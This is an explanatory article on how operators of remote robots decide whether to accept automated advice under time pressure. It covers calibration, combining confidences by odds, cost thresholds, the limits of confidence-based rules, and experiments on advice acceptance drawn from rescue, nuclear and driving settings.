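# Accepting or rejecting automated advice while operating a remote robot under time pressure

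## What does the operator of a remote robot have to decide, and what makes it hard?

Teleoperation is the direct manual control of a robot from a distance, through cameras and a communication link. Rescue teams, nuclear plants and armies use it to work where a person would be in danger or would not fit. Some teleoperated robots come with software called a decision-support system, or adviser, which recommends an action, a diagnosis, a route or a control mode. The operator decides whether to accept or reject the recommendation, often within seconds and without letting go of the controls.

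Suppose an operator is driving a small tracked robot along a corridor in a damaged reactor building, using video that is half a second old. A steel cabinet has fallen across the left side, and the operator plans to pass it on the right, where the floor looks clear. The automated adviser then marks the right side as impassable and recommends either going round through a stairwell or letting the robot's own software drive the next ten metres. It gives no reason. The robot's laser scanner may have detected a hole that the camera missed, or a wet patch may have caused a false reading. The robot keeps moving while the operator decides. Quince, a robot that surveyed the Fukushima reactor buildings from 2011, had a top speed of 1.6 metres a second, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2012). At that speed, a half-second delay puts the robot 0.8 metres, about its own length, beyond where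 the screen shows it.

### The forms of advice

The simplest advice names an action, such as stop, reverse or close the gripper. A diagnosis tells the operator what the sensors have probably found, such as a survivor or a gas leak, and leaves the operator to decide what to do. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004), a first-hand account of the robots at the World Trade Center after the attacks of September 2001, mentions early diagnostic software that flagged skin colour, heat and motion in a robot's camera picture, which researchers had demonstrated at a fire academy a year before.

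Advice on route and speed often appears as a coloured layer over the video, showing which ground the robot can cross. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how operators and robots assess terrain, counts such overlays as decision support because they do not constrain the controls. An operator with several robots must also decide which one to help when one of them fails, as *Towards Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Robotics* (Bhattacharyya, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes. The adviser may also recommend switching between manual and autonomous driving. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) cites several systems that suggest such a change and leave the operator to make it.

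Some of this advice is much easier to check than the rest. If the adviser flags a patch of skin colour, the operator may be able to settle the matter by looking at the screen again, but they can't check a stairwell that the robot has not reached. To judge a recommendation to hand over the driving, the operator has to compare the software's driving with their own at a moment when the driving may be going badly.

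In what Feng and colleagues call safeguarded teleoperation, a program checks every command and blocks those that would cause a collision or a rollover. Some designs let the operator override the block. In those that don't, the program is not an adviser in this sense, because the operator has nothing to accept or reject.

### Four outcomes, and why only disagreement counts

In the simplest case, the operator has two options, one of which is right. The advice may be right or wrong, and the operator may accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes.

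| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | The robot takes the right course | Under-reliance: good advice goes to waste |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the operator acts on an error | The operator's own judgement prevails, rightly |

An operator over-relies on advice by accepting it when it is wrong, and under-relies by rejecting it when it is right. Either error can change the result only in a disagreement case, where the advice differs from the operator's own first judgement. If the operator already meant to take the stairwell and the adviser recommends it, accepting the advice changes nothing, whether or not the stairwell is a good choice.

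In an invented example of 100 decisions, the operator and the automated adviser are both right 70 times and both wrong 5 times, only the operator is right 10 times, and only the adviser is right 15 times. The operator would get 80 decisions right working alone and 85 by always following the advice. Choosing between the two affects the score only in the 25 cases where one is right and the other is wrong. An operator who always chose correctly in those cases would get 95 right, which is more than either could alone, a result researchers call complementarity. An operator who always chose incorrectly would get 70 right, fewer than either alone.

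An acceptance rate alone is little guide to how often an operator is right. With the same figures, an operator who accepts all 75 agreed recommendations and 15 of the 25 disputed ones has accepted 90% of the advice, but could be right anywhere from 75 to 95 times, depending on which 15 they accepted.

The operator and the software can disagree without anyone having been careless, because they work from different evidence. Feng and colleagues point out that the operator judges the ground from delayed and partial pictures, while the software uses the robot's sensors on the spot. Even with more recent data, the software can be wrong. For example, programs that judge by shape alone may class a bush as an obstacle because it sticks up, while a person sees at once that the robot can push through it. Operators may also reject ground that looks uncertain to them, even though the software rates it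 as passable, or drive on despite a warning because they judge from experience that it is safe.

In the field, operators may also never find out whether their decision was right. At the World Trade Center, one robot filmed three sets of human remains inside a hollow steel beam. Members of the search teams watched the video repeatedly and identified only one of them, a torso. Reviewers in Florida later spotted the others on the tape. Murphy notes that nobody can count such misses, because there is no record of what was there to be found. An operator who wrongly dismissed a cue in that beam would have left believing the dismissal was correct.

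### Pressures that act together

Bhattacharyya and colleagues write that operators in nuclear work, inspection and rescue have to deal with little time, incomplete information and communication delay. They say these operators also face heavy demands on their attention, largely from other tasks.

Crews using robots to search the World Trade Center rubble had little time and poor information. A robot spent on average 6 minutes and 44 seconds inside a void. The crew had only 20 minutes to search one newly opened network of tunnels before the cranes resumed work, so they chose a model more than three times as fast as the usual one. Even when the connection held, information was poor. The camera was blocked for 18% of an average run, often by loose paper that the robots sank into. The video showed neither depth nor a view to the side, so robots got stuck against things just outside the picture.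 The one robot driven by radio had 1 minute and 40 seconds of broken signal and then, seven minutes into its run, lost its connection permanently on the way out. Its safety rope broke when the crew tried to pull it back. Robots controlled by cable avoided this problem but needed a second person to tug the cable about once a minute to stop it tangling.

A robot operator at Fukushima described competing tasks in his diary, which IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* translated in part. His video-game controller had one mode for the tracks and another for the arm. On stairs he needed both, because moving the arm shifted the robot's centre of gravity and kept it from flipping over, so he had to change modes in the middle of the climb. Operators wore as many as five pairs of gloves to work the controls and viewed the screen through a mask. On one shift, just before he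 started work, his radiation alarm went off and would not stop, and he had to decide whether to believe it. A supervisor told him that somebody had set it up wrongly and that he should carry on, and he did.

These pressures make each other worse. The natural way to check a doubtful recommendation is to stop, turn the camera and look again. Every second of delay makes that slower, and a deadline makes the lost time matter more. If dust covers the lens, the second look may show nothing. Murphy records that operators of the small cable-driven robots spent roughly a tenth of their running time adjusting the headlights, although they knew that the camera corrected its own brightness and cancelled the effect. They told the researchers that they were trying anything to get a better view.

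Cognitive load is the share of a person's limited attention and working memory that a task takes up. Varga and Haidegger (2026), in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, divide the load of teleoperation into five stages. The operator perceives cues from the remote site, combines them into a picture of the scene and the robot, projects what will happen next, decides, and carries out the decision through the controls. An automated adviser can take over some of the perceiving and projecting, for instance by pointing out a hole in the floor. But it also gives the operator a second opinion to weigh before deciding, which takes attention too. Whether the help outweighs the added load has to be tested, and the answer will differ between an operator whose robot is parked and one whose robot is halfway up a staircase.

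### How much the machine decides

A level of autonomy is the degree to which software controls the robot's behaviour, from pure teleoperation to full autonomy. A robot may offer several levels. In human-initiative control only the operator can switch between them, while in mixed-initiative control the software can too.

Feng and colleagues describe four modes along this range and stress that real systems blend them. In direct teleoperation, the operator commands speed and steering, and the software at most annotates the picture. In safeguarded teleoperation, the software also blocks dangerous commands. Under shared control, the operator gives a direction or a goal and the software works out the motion. This creates a new problem because the software may override a reasonable command. In supervised autonomy, the robot navigates on its own, and the operator sets the objectives and steps in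 when something goes wrong.

The decision about advice changes as the operator moves from steering by hand to supervising. An operator who is steering knows what the robot has just been doing but has little attention to spare for a recommendation. When supervising, the operator has attention to spare but may have to work out the situation from scratch before judging whether the recommendation makes sense.

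### From the World Trade Center to the DARPA finals

The first known use of robots in urban search and rescue was in September 2001. Between 11 and 21 September, crews took robots out eight times, used them on four of those occasions and searched eight voids. People drove all the robots by hand. Murphy attributes this to the complexity of the rubble, the limits of the sensors and the reluctance of rescue workers. Another reason was that the software that flagged possible victims ran on an older robot and was hard to transfer to its successor. Murphy thought full autonomy undesirable for the near term, partly because rescue workers did not trust it. *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response* (Casper and Murphy, 2003) examined the response and was the first study of how people and robots worked together in an unstaged rescue.

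Ten years later, an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Some of the robots that went in had autonomous abilities, but the people in charge still chose pure teleoperation. Chiou and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust, which they consider typical of industries where mistakes have very serious consequences. The operator's diary suggests that preferring a human navigator was reasonable, because the robot's compass display became useless indoors, while he and his colleagues knew the plant well enough to locate individual pipes and cables from memory.

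The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US Department of Defense's research agency, posed the same problem. At its finals in June 2015, 23 teams sent robots to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve and cut through a wall, over a communication link that the organisers deliberately degraded. Norton, Ober and colleagues watched 20 of the teams in their control rooms for *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017). A later report from the same study, by Boston Engineering (2022), says that no robot they observed worked without some operator input, and that the top teams used markedly different amounts of autonomy. One operator might click on a destination and let the software place every footstep, while another might place each footstep individually.

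That finding is weaker evidence about autonomy than it seems, because the teams also used different robots. Robots that could stand without actively balancing took four of the top five places, regardless of their software.

The study documents well how the operator and the software divided the work, and how that arrangement failed. The operator laid a virtual model of the valve over the three-dimensional scan of the scene, and the software then computed and carried out the grasp. When the link was bad, the scan went out of date, and some robots reached out and closed the hand correctly but held nothing, because the valve was beside the hand. The grasp could look fine on the operator's display.

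### Remote operation in 2026

Varga and Haidegger compare surgery, remote driving, care and industrial handling, and find that routine large-scale use of remote robots is still rare in many areas after six decades of research. They argue that operator skill, workload and awkward interfaces are now bigger obstacles than the network. By their figures, telesurgery works best with a delay below 200 milliseconds, precise industrial work needs less than 50, and many care tasks tolerate 500, all of which 5G networks can deliver under favourable conditions. In their own small demonstration, five people used a surgical robot to guide a loop along a wire over a link with less than 20 milliseconds of delay, and performance still varied strongly with experience. The argument is plausible for a hospital or a factory, but delay remains part of the problem in a collapsed building, where conditions are not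 favourable.

War has greatly expanded the use of remote ground robots. Ukrainian forces ran more than 25,000 missions with them in August 2026, for supply, evacuation and combat, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Some of these robots can now drive themselves in limited conditions. In November, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that a robot had driven itself almost 20 kilometres along a route soldiers had scanned beforehand, while its crew watched for mines and drones. A few days later, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) described another operation, which the system's maker, Tencore, called the first of its kind in the world, though in an earlier interview the company had said only "maybe" of its first combat mission. Since single autonomous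 drives still make the news, people are probably steering on most other missions.

Driverless cars are near the other end of the range. Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by August 2026, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that its vehicles kept encountering situations they had no script for. If such a vehicle has a remote supervisor, that person must decide what to do in these situations without having driven the road that led to them.

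## When is accepting the advice the right choice?

Accepting advice is the right choice when, given what the operator can know at the time, it has a lower expected loss than rejecting it. The outcome does not show whether the choice was right, because an operator can accept well-founded advice and still end up in a hole, or ignore it and get through by luck. The operator therefore needs to estimate the chance that the advice is right, how bad each possible mistake would be, and how much harm any delay would do.

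In another version of the damaged corridor example, the operator is 70% sure that the right side is passable. The adviser recommends the stairwell and displays a confidence of 80%. Exactly one of the two routes is right.

### Calibration

These percentages help only if they are calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. When a calibrated person or machine gives judgements 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. A single decision cannot show whether someone or something is calibrated, because calibration describes accuracy over many judgements.

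A calibrated adviser may still not help an operator decide which recommendations to accept. If it is right 80% of the time and always displays 80% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but the display can't help the operator tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term metacognitive sensitivity for the ability to attach higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A common measure of it is AUROC2, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Engineers can often fix calibration by rescaling the confidence scores, but improving sensitivity usually means changing the model or its training. Calibration and sensitivity are easy to confuse. Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, call their advisers well or poorly calibrated according to AUROC2, which measures sensitivity.

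### The odds rule

The odds of a judgement are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. The adviser's odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the operator's are 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. We can combine these odds if we assume that both routes were equally likely to be right before anyone looked, and that the operator and the adviser err independently, meaning a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

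Now imagine 100 corridors with these same confidences. Both are right in 56 of them (0.7 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 6. Only the operator is right in 14, and only the adviser is right in 24. They disagree in 38 corridors, and the adviser is right in 24 of those, or 63%. The odds are 24 to 14, or 1.71, which is the adviser's odds divided by the operator's:

odds that the adviser is right = adviser's odds / operator's odds = 4 / 2.33 = 1.71

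Dividing 1.71 by 2.71 turns the odds back into a probability of 0.63 that the advice is right. This is well below the 80% on the screen because the operator's own judgement is evidence against the advice. If both mistakes are equally bad, the operator should still take the stairwell.

*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) defends this rule as a shortcut for people who learn how strongly someone else believes something, and traces it to an 1857 article by George Boole. The paper states both opinions about the same option, so it multiplies their odds. The operator gives the stairwell a 30% chance, or odds of about 0.43, and multiplying that by the adviser's odds of 4 again gives 1.71. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), Dietrich showed in 2010 that, for opinions about objective chances, this multiplication in effect adds the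 other party's evidence to one's own. This suits an operator who gets only a number from the adviser, without reasons.

Under the same rule, agreement raises confidence. If the operator had also favoured the stairwell, with 70% confidence, the combined odds would be 2.33 × 4 = 9.33, a probability of 90%. Averaging the two confidences would give only 75%. Easwaran and colleagues see it as a drawback that averaging can never make a person more confident than the more confident of the two.

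Multiplying the two judges' odds assumes that both options were equally likely at the start. If one was more likely, both judges have already allowed for that, so multiplying counts it twice, and the result must be divided once by the prior odds. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, but two independent flags mean 83%. Multiplying the odds from the two 6.5% estimates without correcting for the prior would give about half a percent. Survivors in rubble are also rare, so two weak signs of one, from the operator and from a victim detector, may together be a good reason to stop.

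### When one mistake costs more than the other

Suppose the stairwell could trap the robot for good, so that wrongly accepting the advice is three times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. If a wrong rejection counts as a loss of one unit, accepting has an expected loss of 0.37 × 3 = 1.11 units, and rejecting has an expected loss of 0.63 × 1 = 0.63 units. The operator should therefore reject the advice, even though it has a 63% chance of being right.

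The break-even probability is the loss from a wrong acceptance divided by the sum of the losses from a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection, here 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If the operator is 70% sure the advice is wrong, the adviser would need odds of 7, or a confidence of 87.5%, to reach that threshold. If the two losses were reversed, the threshold would fall to 0.25, and the operator should accept some advice that is probably wrong. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) uses the same rule for a yes-or-no investment, which should go ahead only if the probability of success exceeds the cost as a share of the payoff.

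This makes error counts hard to interpret. An operator who correctly rejects the stairwell every time will still reject good advice in 63% of cases, and an experiment that scores only accuracy will count each of those rejections as under-reliance.

### When a second look is worth the time

The operator could also stop, turn the camera and look again. Suppose this takes 10 seconds and raises the chance of a right choice from 0.63 to 0.90, with wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the advice equally harmful. The gain is 0.27 of the value of deciding correctly, so the check is worthwhile only if each second of delay loses less than about 2.7% of that value. If a slow link stretches the check to 20 seconds, the limit falls to about 1.3%. Even for a perfect 10-second check, the limit would be 3.7% a second.

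Amin and colleagues define the value of information as the most a signal can reduce expected loss, compared with the best decision without it. This value is never negative, because a person can ignore the signal, but a check can still be a bad idea because of the time it takes. The value of a check also depends on how uncertain the decision was beforehand. If the operator and the adviser had agreed on the stairwell, the probability would already be 0.90, and a check that could do no better than that would gain nothing.

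Serious mistakes justify slower checks. Suppose a wrong acceptance is three times as bad as a wrong rejection, and the loss from a wrong rejection is 1 unit. A check that leaves the operator wrong one time in ten, whichever route is right, then cuts the expected loss from 0.63 units to 0.17. The check is worth making if each second of delay adds a loss of less than about 4.6% of a wrong rejection.

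### Following whoever is more confident

When wrongly accepting the advice is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 0.5, or odds of 1. The ratio of the adviser's odds to the operator's exceeds 1 exactly when the adviser is more confident. So under the assumptions so far, the best policy in a disagreement is to take the answer of whichever is more confident. This is the maximum-confidence rule, which Nguyen and colleagues tested on people driving simulated robots. It needs no arithmetic, which helps an operator who is busy controlling the robot.

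Li and Steyvers reach the same policy by looking for a switch-point, the displayed confidence at which the adviser's actual accuracy equals the operator's. The operator should accept the advice when the displayed confidence is above the switch-point. For a calibrated adviser, the switch-point is the operator's own confidence.

Their formula also shows that the more accurate adviser is not always the more useful one. Suppose an operator is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time. With an adviser that is right 80% of the time but has an AUROC2 of only 0.55, the operator can be right 80% of the time. With an adviser that is right only 70% of the time but has an AUROC2 of 0.85, this rises slightly, to about 81%, even though the second adviser makes 50% more mistakes than the first. In their experiment, 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in a noisy animation, and they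 did better when the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply.

Some experiments judge people by a cruder standard, based on average ability. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, hold that people should follow an aid if it is better than they are at telling the cases apart, and otherwise work without it. They had 80 students sort products as sound or faulty and measured their accuracy with d′, which rises as someone gets better at telling the two apart. The students averaged 1.79 alone. Some then worked with an aid that scored 2.6, but reached only 2.0 when they got no feedback on their decisions. Others had an aid that scored 1.05, and dropped to 1.6. The students had given too little weight to the good aid and too much to the poor one.

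However, the standard is too strict about the poor aid, whose cues were right 70% of the time. If its errors were independent of the students', following it whenever they were less than 70% sure, as the odds rule recommends, would have made them slightly more accurate. They became less accurate instead, so they must have followed it at the wrong moments.

### Complementarity

If every decision were like the corridor, with the operator at 70% and the adviser at 80%, an operator following the maximum-confidence rule would always accept the advice and be right 80% of the time. This is the same accuracy as the adviser's, so the rule could not achieve complementarity, a joint decision more accurate than either party's alone.

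The gain comes from confidence varying between decisions. Suppose the adviser is always 80% sure, while the operator is 95% sure in half the decisions and 55% sure in the rest. The operator alone is right 75% of the time. Under the rule, they use the operator's choice when the operator is 95% sure and the adviser's choice otherwise, so together they are right 87.5% of the time.

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes complementarity from the weaker standard of doing better with an AI than without one. Many studies have met that weaker standard with an AI that was more accurate than the people, who could have improved just by always following its advice. Researchers also define complementarity differently. Nguyen and colleagues require only that the joint decision be at least as accurate as either party's. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling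 of human–AI complementarity*, require a person paired with a machine to outperform both a pair of people and a pair of machines.

Success by the strict definition is uncommon. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), which announced a large meta-analysis, reports that combinations of people and AI often made worse decisions than the better of the two alone. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) describes a success and attributes it to well-calibrated confidence and to teammates who made different mistakes.

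### Miscalibration and shared evidence

The maximum-confidence rule can fail when one mistake is worse than the other, as the three-to-one case showed. It can also fail when both mistakes are equally bad, if confidence is miscalibrated. If the adviser displays 80% but is right only 65% of the time at that level, its real odds of being right are 1.86 to 1. The chance that it is right in the disagreement drops to 0.44, yet an operator following the rule would still send the robot to the stairwell. Operators can be miscalibrated too. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information and partly because they underrated the AI.

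If the operator and the automated system overstate their confidence in the same way, the more confident one is still more likely to be right, so the rule of following it still works. But the cost threshold becomes unreliable, because it depends on the actual probabilities.

Shared evidence is harder to correct for, because it can make the rule fail even when the adviser and operator are both perfectly calibrated. Suppose the adviser has no laser scanner and works from the same dusty video as the operator. The video suggests that the right side is impassable, and such images are correct 80% of the time, so the adviser is 80% sure. The operator has taken the video into account too, but also remembers from years in the plant that the floor there is sound, and such memories are correct about 90% of the time. The memory gives odds of about 9.3 to 1 that the right side is passable, and the video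 gives odds of 4 to 1 that it isn't. Together they leave the operator 70% sure that it is passable.

This case looks the same on the screen as the original disagreement. But the operator has already taken the picture into account, so the advice adds no new information. The chance that the adviser is right is 30%, not 63%, and following the maximum-confidence rule leads to the wrong route.

Amin and colleagues measure this problem with an overlap coefficient, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. They split the effect of advice into the value of its new information and a penalty for misusing it. One form of misuse is correlation neglect, which is treating the AI's opinion as independent when it rests partly on the same evidence. When the overlap is complete, as in the dusty corridor, where the coefficient is 1, the advice adds no new information and giving it any weight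 does harm. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, while a strong enough one improves them. New sensors can change the overlap, so a laser scanner may help the operator in a way that a better program for reading the same video would not.

There is little evidence on how much people and machines make the same errors, and the results vary with the task. Steyvers and colleagues gave people and image-recognition programs the same 4,800 images, blurred by different amounts of noise. In one comparison, the correlation between a person's and a program's scores was about 0.4, against about 0.7 between two people. So a person and a program can make partly different errors on the same degraded image, although still images are easier than delayed video from a moving robot. Byun and Wilder compared the errors of people and language models in forecasting and found a correlation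 of 0.96 on one set of questions but 0.22 on another.

In one model, advice is sure to help someone who does not know how good the AI is if the AI's predictions have some minimum connection with the truth and its errors do not tend to go the same way as the person's. If the errors do tend to go the same way, a guaranteed gain requires a better AI or a less accurate person, in proportion to the correlation between their errors.

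### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that these failures are not peculiar to the maximum-confidence rule. Their theorem covers decisions between two options where the goal is to be right as often as possible. Two or more judges each give a calibrated probability, and a fixed rule turns those probabilities, and nothing else, into an answer. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the worst judge, whatever the pattern of cases. Every reliable rule, they prove, always follows the same judge, except possibly when another judge is completely certain. (If the favoured judge is at exactly 50%, the rule must always pick the same option.)

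An example adapted from their proof has 38 corridors and uses the same confidences as before. The camera cannot show a hole in a damp floor, and the adviser's scanner gives the same reading for a damp floor as for deep water.

| On the right side | Corridors | Right route | Operator | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damp but sound floor | 7 | Right side | Right side, 70% | Stairwell, 80% |
| Damp floor with a hole | 3 | Stairwell | Right side, 70% | Stairwell, certain |
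| Deep water | 28 | Stairwell | Stairwell, certain | Stairwell, 80% |

The operator and the adviser are both calibrated. The operator is 70% sure in ten corridors and right in seven of them, and the adviser is 80% sure in 35 and right in 28. The maximum-confidence rule picks the stairwell in every corridor, so it fails in the seven where the floor is sound. The adviser alone makes the same seven mistakes, and the operator alone makes only three. If we add 38 corridors in which the operator and the adviser swap roles, the rule does worse than either of them alone, with 14 mistakes in 76 corridors compared with 10 for each.

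The proof extends this to any rule that does not always follow the same judge. Such a rule must overrule each judge at some combination of confidences. For each judge, Peng and colleagues build a set of cases around that combination in which the rule is less accurate than the judge it overrules and no more accurate than the others. In a mixture of all these sets, the rule is less accurate than every judge.

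This is consistent with the earlier derivation, which assumed that errors were independent. Under that assumption, an adviser that is 80% confident is right 63% of the time when it disagrees with an operator who is 70% confident. In the table, these two confidence levels occur together only when the floor is sound, and the adviser is then always wrong. The decision depends on how often the adviser is right in this kind of disagreement, which can't be determined from how often each judge is right at a given confidence, even if both are calibrated.

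Peng and colleagues see two solutions, independent errors or data on how the judges behave together. Nobody can guarantee that an operator's errors are independent of an adviser's, so the crew would need a record of past disagreements and how they turned out. Telling 63% from a coin toss at this one pair of confidence levels would take roughly 60 disagreements with known outcomes, and a crew that never learns what was behind the rubble cannot collect any. The exception for certainty allows a more modest arrangement, in which one side normally decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors, but even 95% confidence is not enough for the guarantee to hold.

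The theorem applies only to rules based on the confidence figures alone, and an operator may know more. An operator who knew which things the scanner confuses, and that it always recognises a hole, could judge all 38 corridors in the table correctly. If this operator saw no deep water and the adviser was only 80% confident, they would know that the floor was sound and drive on.

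## Does advice help people who operate robots, and how often do they follow it?

In most experiments, robot operators do better with advice than without it, and they follow most of the advice they get. But few of these experiments included wrong advice, so most can't show whether operators would reject it.

### One operator and ten robots

In the largest experiments, now almost a decade old, Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues tested an automated adviser on more than 150 people, each supervising ten robots (*Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration*, 2017). Some worked in a simulated warehouse, where robots brought shelves to packing stations. Others searched a building or a yard for green objects, which stood in for victims or fires. The robots travelled on their own, but they got stuck, lost sensors or stopped for the operator to check an object they had found. The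 operator had to choose which robot to deal with first. The adviser used the screen and a headset to recommend one action at a time, such as freeing a particular robot.

The software scored each possible action by adding up what the team would achieve while the operator carried it out and afterwards. In an invented example, ten minutes remain in the warehouse, and the team is filling 1.5 orders a minute because a fallen box blocks an aisle. Clearing the box takes one minute, and the rate drops to 1 during that time because the robots must keep away. The rate then rises to 2, for a score of 1 × 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 orders. Freeing a stuck robot takes two minutes, during which the rate stays at 1.5, and then raises it only to 1.8. The score is 2 × 1.5 + 8 × 1.8 = 17.4 orders, so the software would recommend clearing the box.

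Rosenfeld and colleagues estimated the real rates from 150 hours of simulation with no operator, and used data from 30 students to estimate how long each action takes. For the search, the software chose the action that most reduced the expected time to the next find. The researchers measured perceived workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with scales from 0 to 100 for factors such as mental demand, time demand and frustration.

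| Task | People | Result without advice | Result with advice | Workload without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated warehouse | 30, in two groups | 22 of 26 orders | 24 of 26 orders | 50 and 55 |
| Search, simulated office | 16 | 31.2 of 40 objects | 37.7 of 40 objects | 62 and 55 |
| Search, real office and robots | 12 | 7 of 20 objects | 14.1 of 20 objects | 62 and 55 |
| Search, simulated yard | 16 | 30.1 of 40 objects | 34.1 of 40 objects | 61 and 57 |

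All four gains in performance were statistically significant, but none of the differences in workload reached the usual 5% level. Advice helped most with the real robots, although only 12 people took part. Some of them said they were afraid of damaging the robots, and Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that this stress gave an adviser more opportunity to help. The ten robots' combined idle time fell by only 16%, which can't alone explain twice as many finds. The robots also covered about 50% more ground, so the advice probably helped operators choose where to send them as well as rescue them faster.

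The preparations for the warehouse experiment included an accidental test of bad advice. The 30 students who supplied the timings had a cruder adviser that listed jobs in the order they came up, regardless of urgency. They earned one shekel for each order they packed and half a shekel for each recommendation they followed. On average they packed fewer than 8 orders, while the students who later worked without any adviser packed 22, though on their second attempt. The result shows how much a badly ordered list of jobs can reduce output, but not how willingly people would follow one if they weren't paid to.

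### What an acceptance rate counts

In the search task, operators followed more than 95% of the advice. In the warehouse, computer science students followed 91.6% when the adviser considered only the next action, but 80.6% when it planned two actions ahead. They still packed more orders with the two-step adviser, 25 compared with 23.8.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that people may reject advice when they can't see the reason for it, and that the reason is harder to see when the benefit comes two steps later. Another of their experiments casts doubt on this. Students from other subjects, working through a different series of orders and breakdowns, followed more than 98% of the advice from both a two-step and a three-step adviser. They may have relied on it because they were less confident with the technology, or because the new series was harder. Both the students and the series had changed,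 so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

These rates also overstate the adviser's influence, because Rosenfeld and colleagues counted advice as accepted whenever the operator took the recommended action while the advice was on the screen, even if the operator was about to do so anyway.

Acceptance rates are similar in calmer tasks. In *NarraGuide* (2025), 20 people explored a museum remotely, with no deadline, through a robot that ran on a language model. On average, they accepted 2.9 of its suggestions and rejected 0.9, an acceptance rate of 76%.

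### Advice while driving or supervising

Someone steering a single vehicle has only a moment to consider advice. Trabelsi, Shabat and colleagues (*Advice Provision in Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2023) tested their TeleOperator Advisor on 22 people, mostly computer science students. Participants took over cars in a driving simulator and steered with the arrow keys. Each person completed six short drives with advice and six without. Half the drives involved overtaking a slow vehicle on a highway, and the others involved traffic lights that turned red as the car approached.

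In principle, the software scores every action against weighted goals. For overtaking, the weights were 0.6 for avoiding a collision, 0.2 for avoiding excessive mental load, and 0.1 each for keeping a safe distance and avoiding emergency braking. The researchers had too little data to calculate these scores directly, so they wrote rules instead. The software recommended slowing down if the car was less than two seconds from hitting the one in front. It recommended overtaking only if the left lane would stay clear for as long as the individual operator needed. A reaction test gave the first estimate of that time, and after each manoeuvre the software updated it to a weighted average of seven parts old estimate and one part new measurement.

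With the advice, people ran an average of 0.18 red lights each, compared with 0.82 without it. This is a clear benefit, but the adviser could only recommend stopping or give no advice, so a simple reminder to watch the lights might have achieved much of it. People also braked for longer with the advice, 4.4 seconds compared with 3.5, which Trabelsi and colleagues say could reflect either caution or poorer planning.

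The overtaking results were weaker. There were 15 collisions in 66 drives with advice and 15 in 66 without. Three people who watched recordings with the advice hidden rated the assisted overtakes as more efficient, but not significantly safer. Average NASA-TLX workload scores over both tasks fell from 47.6 to 40.8 with advice, mostly because operators reported less frustration, effort and mental demand, though they did not feel less rushed.

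Advice doesn't always make a measurable difference. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues (2024) had ten certified drone pilots supervise four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. When a battery began to drain too fast or the weather worsened, an assistant explained the risk and preselected a response, such as landing all the drones. The pilots did not perform significantly better, in the statistical sense, with the assistant, and their workload scores were about 21 with it and 22 without. Ten people are too few to reveal a modest benefit, and with scores that low there was little workload to relieve.

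A supervisor with a second task, which the pilots did not have, may miss the moment when a robot needs help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervised a robot while also classifying objects. They found it hard to divide their attention, and mostly looked for visible signs of trouble, such as a robot slowing down or returning to ground it had explored. Software that had learned when an intervention would help sent fewer alerts than software with a fixed threshold. People did better with the learned alerts, and reported less workload than with the fixed threshold or no alerts.

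Newer advisers can interpret pictures and explain themselves in ordinary language, but there is still little evidence about how they affect operators. Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, asked seven people to monitor a simulated drone mission for about five minutes with and without such an adviser. Participants' ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration were each about one point lower on a five-point scale with the adviser. The researchers collected only these self-reports and did not measure whether people made better decisions.

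### When some of the advice is wrong

Rosenfeld, Trabelsi, Dulchinos, Saha and their colleagues meant their main advice to be good, so an operator who accepted every recommendation without thinking could have done very well in their experiments. To find out whether people reject the right recommendations, researchers have to include some that people should reject, as Nguyen and colleagues did with advisers of differing quality.

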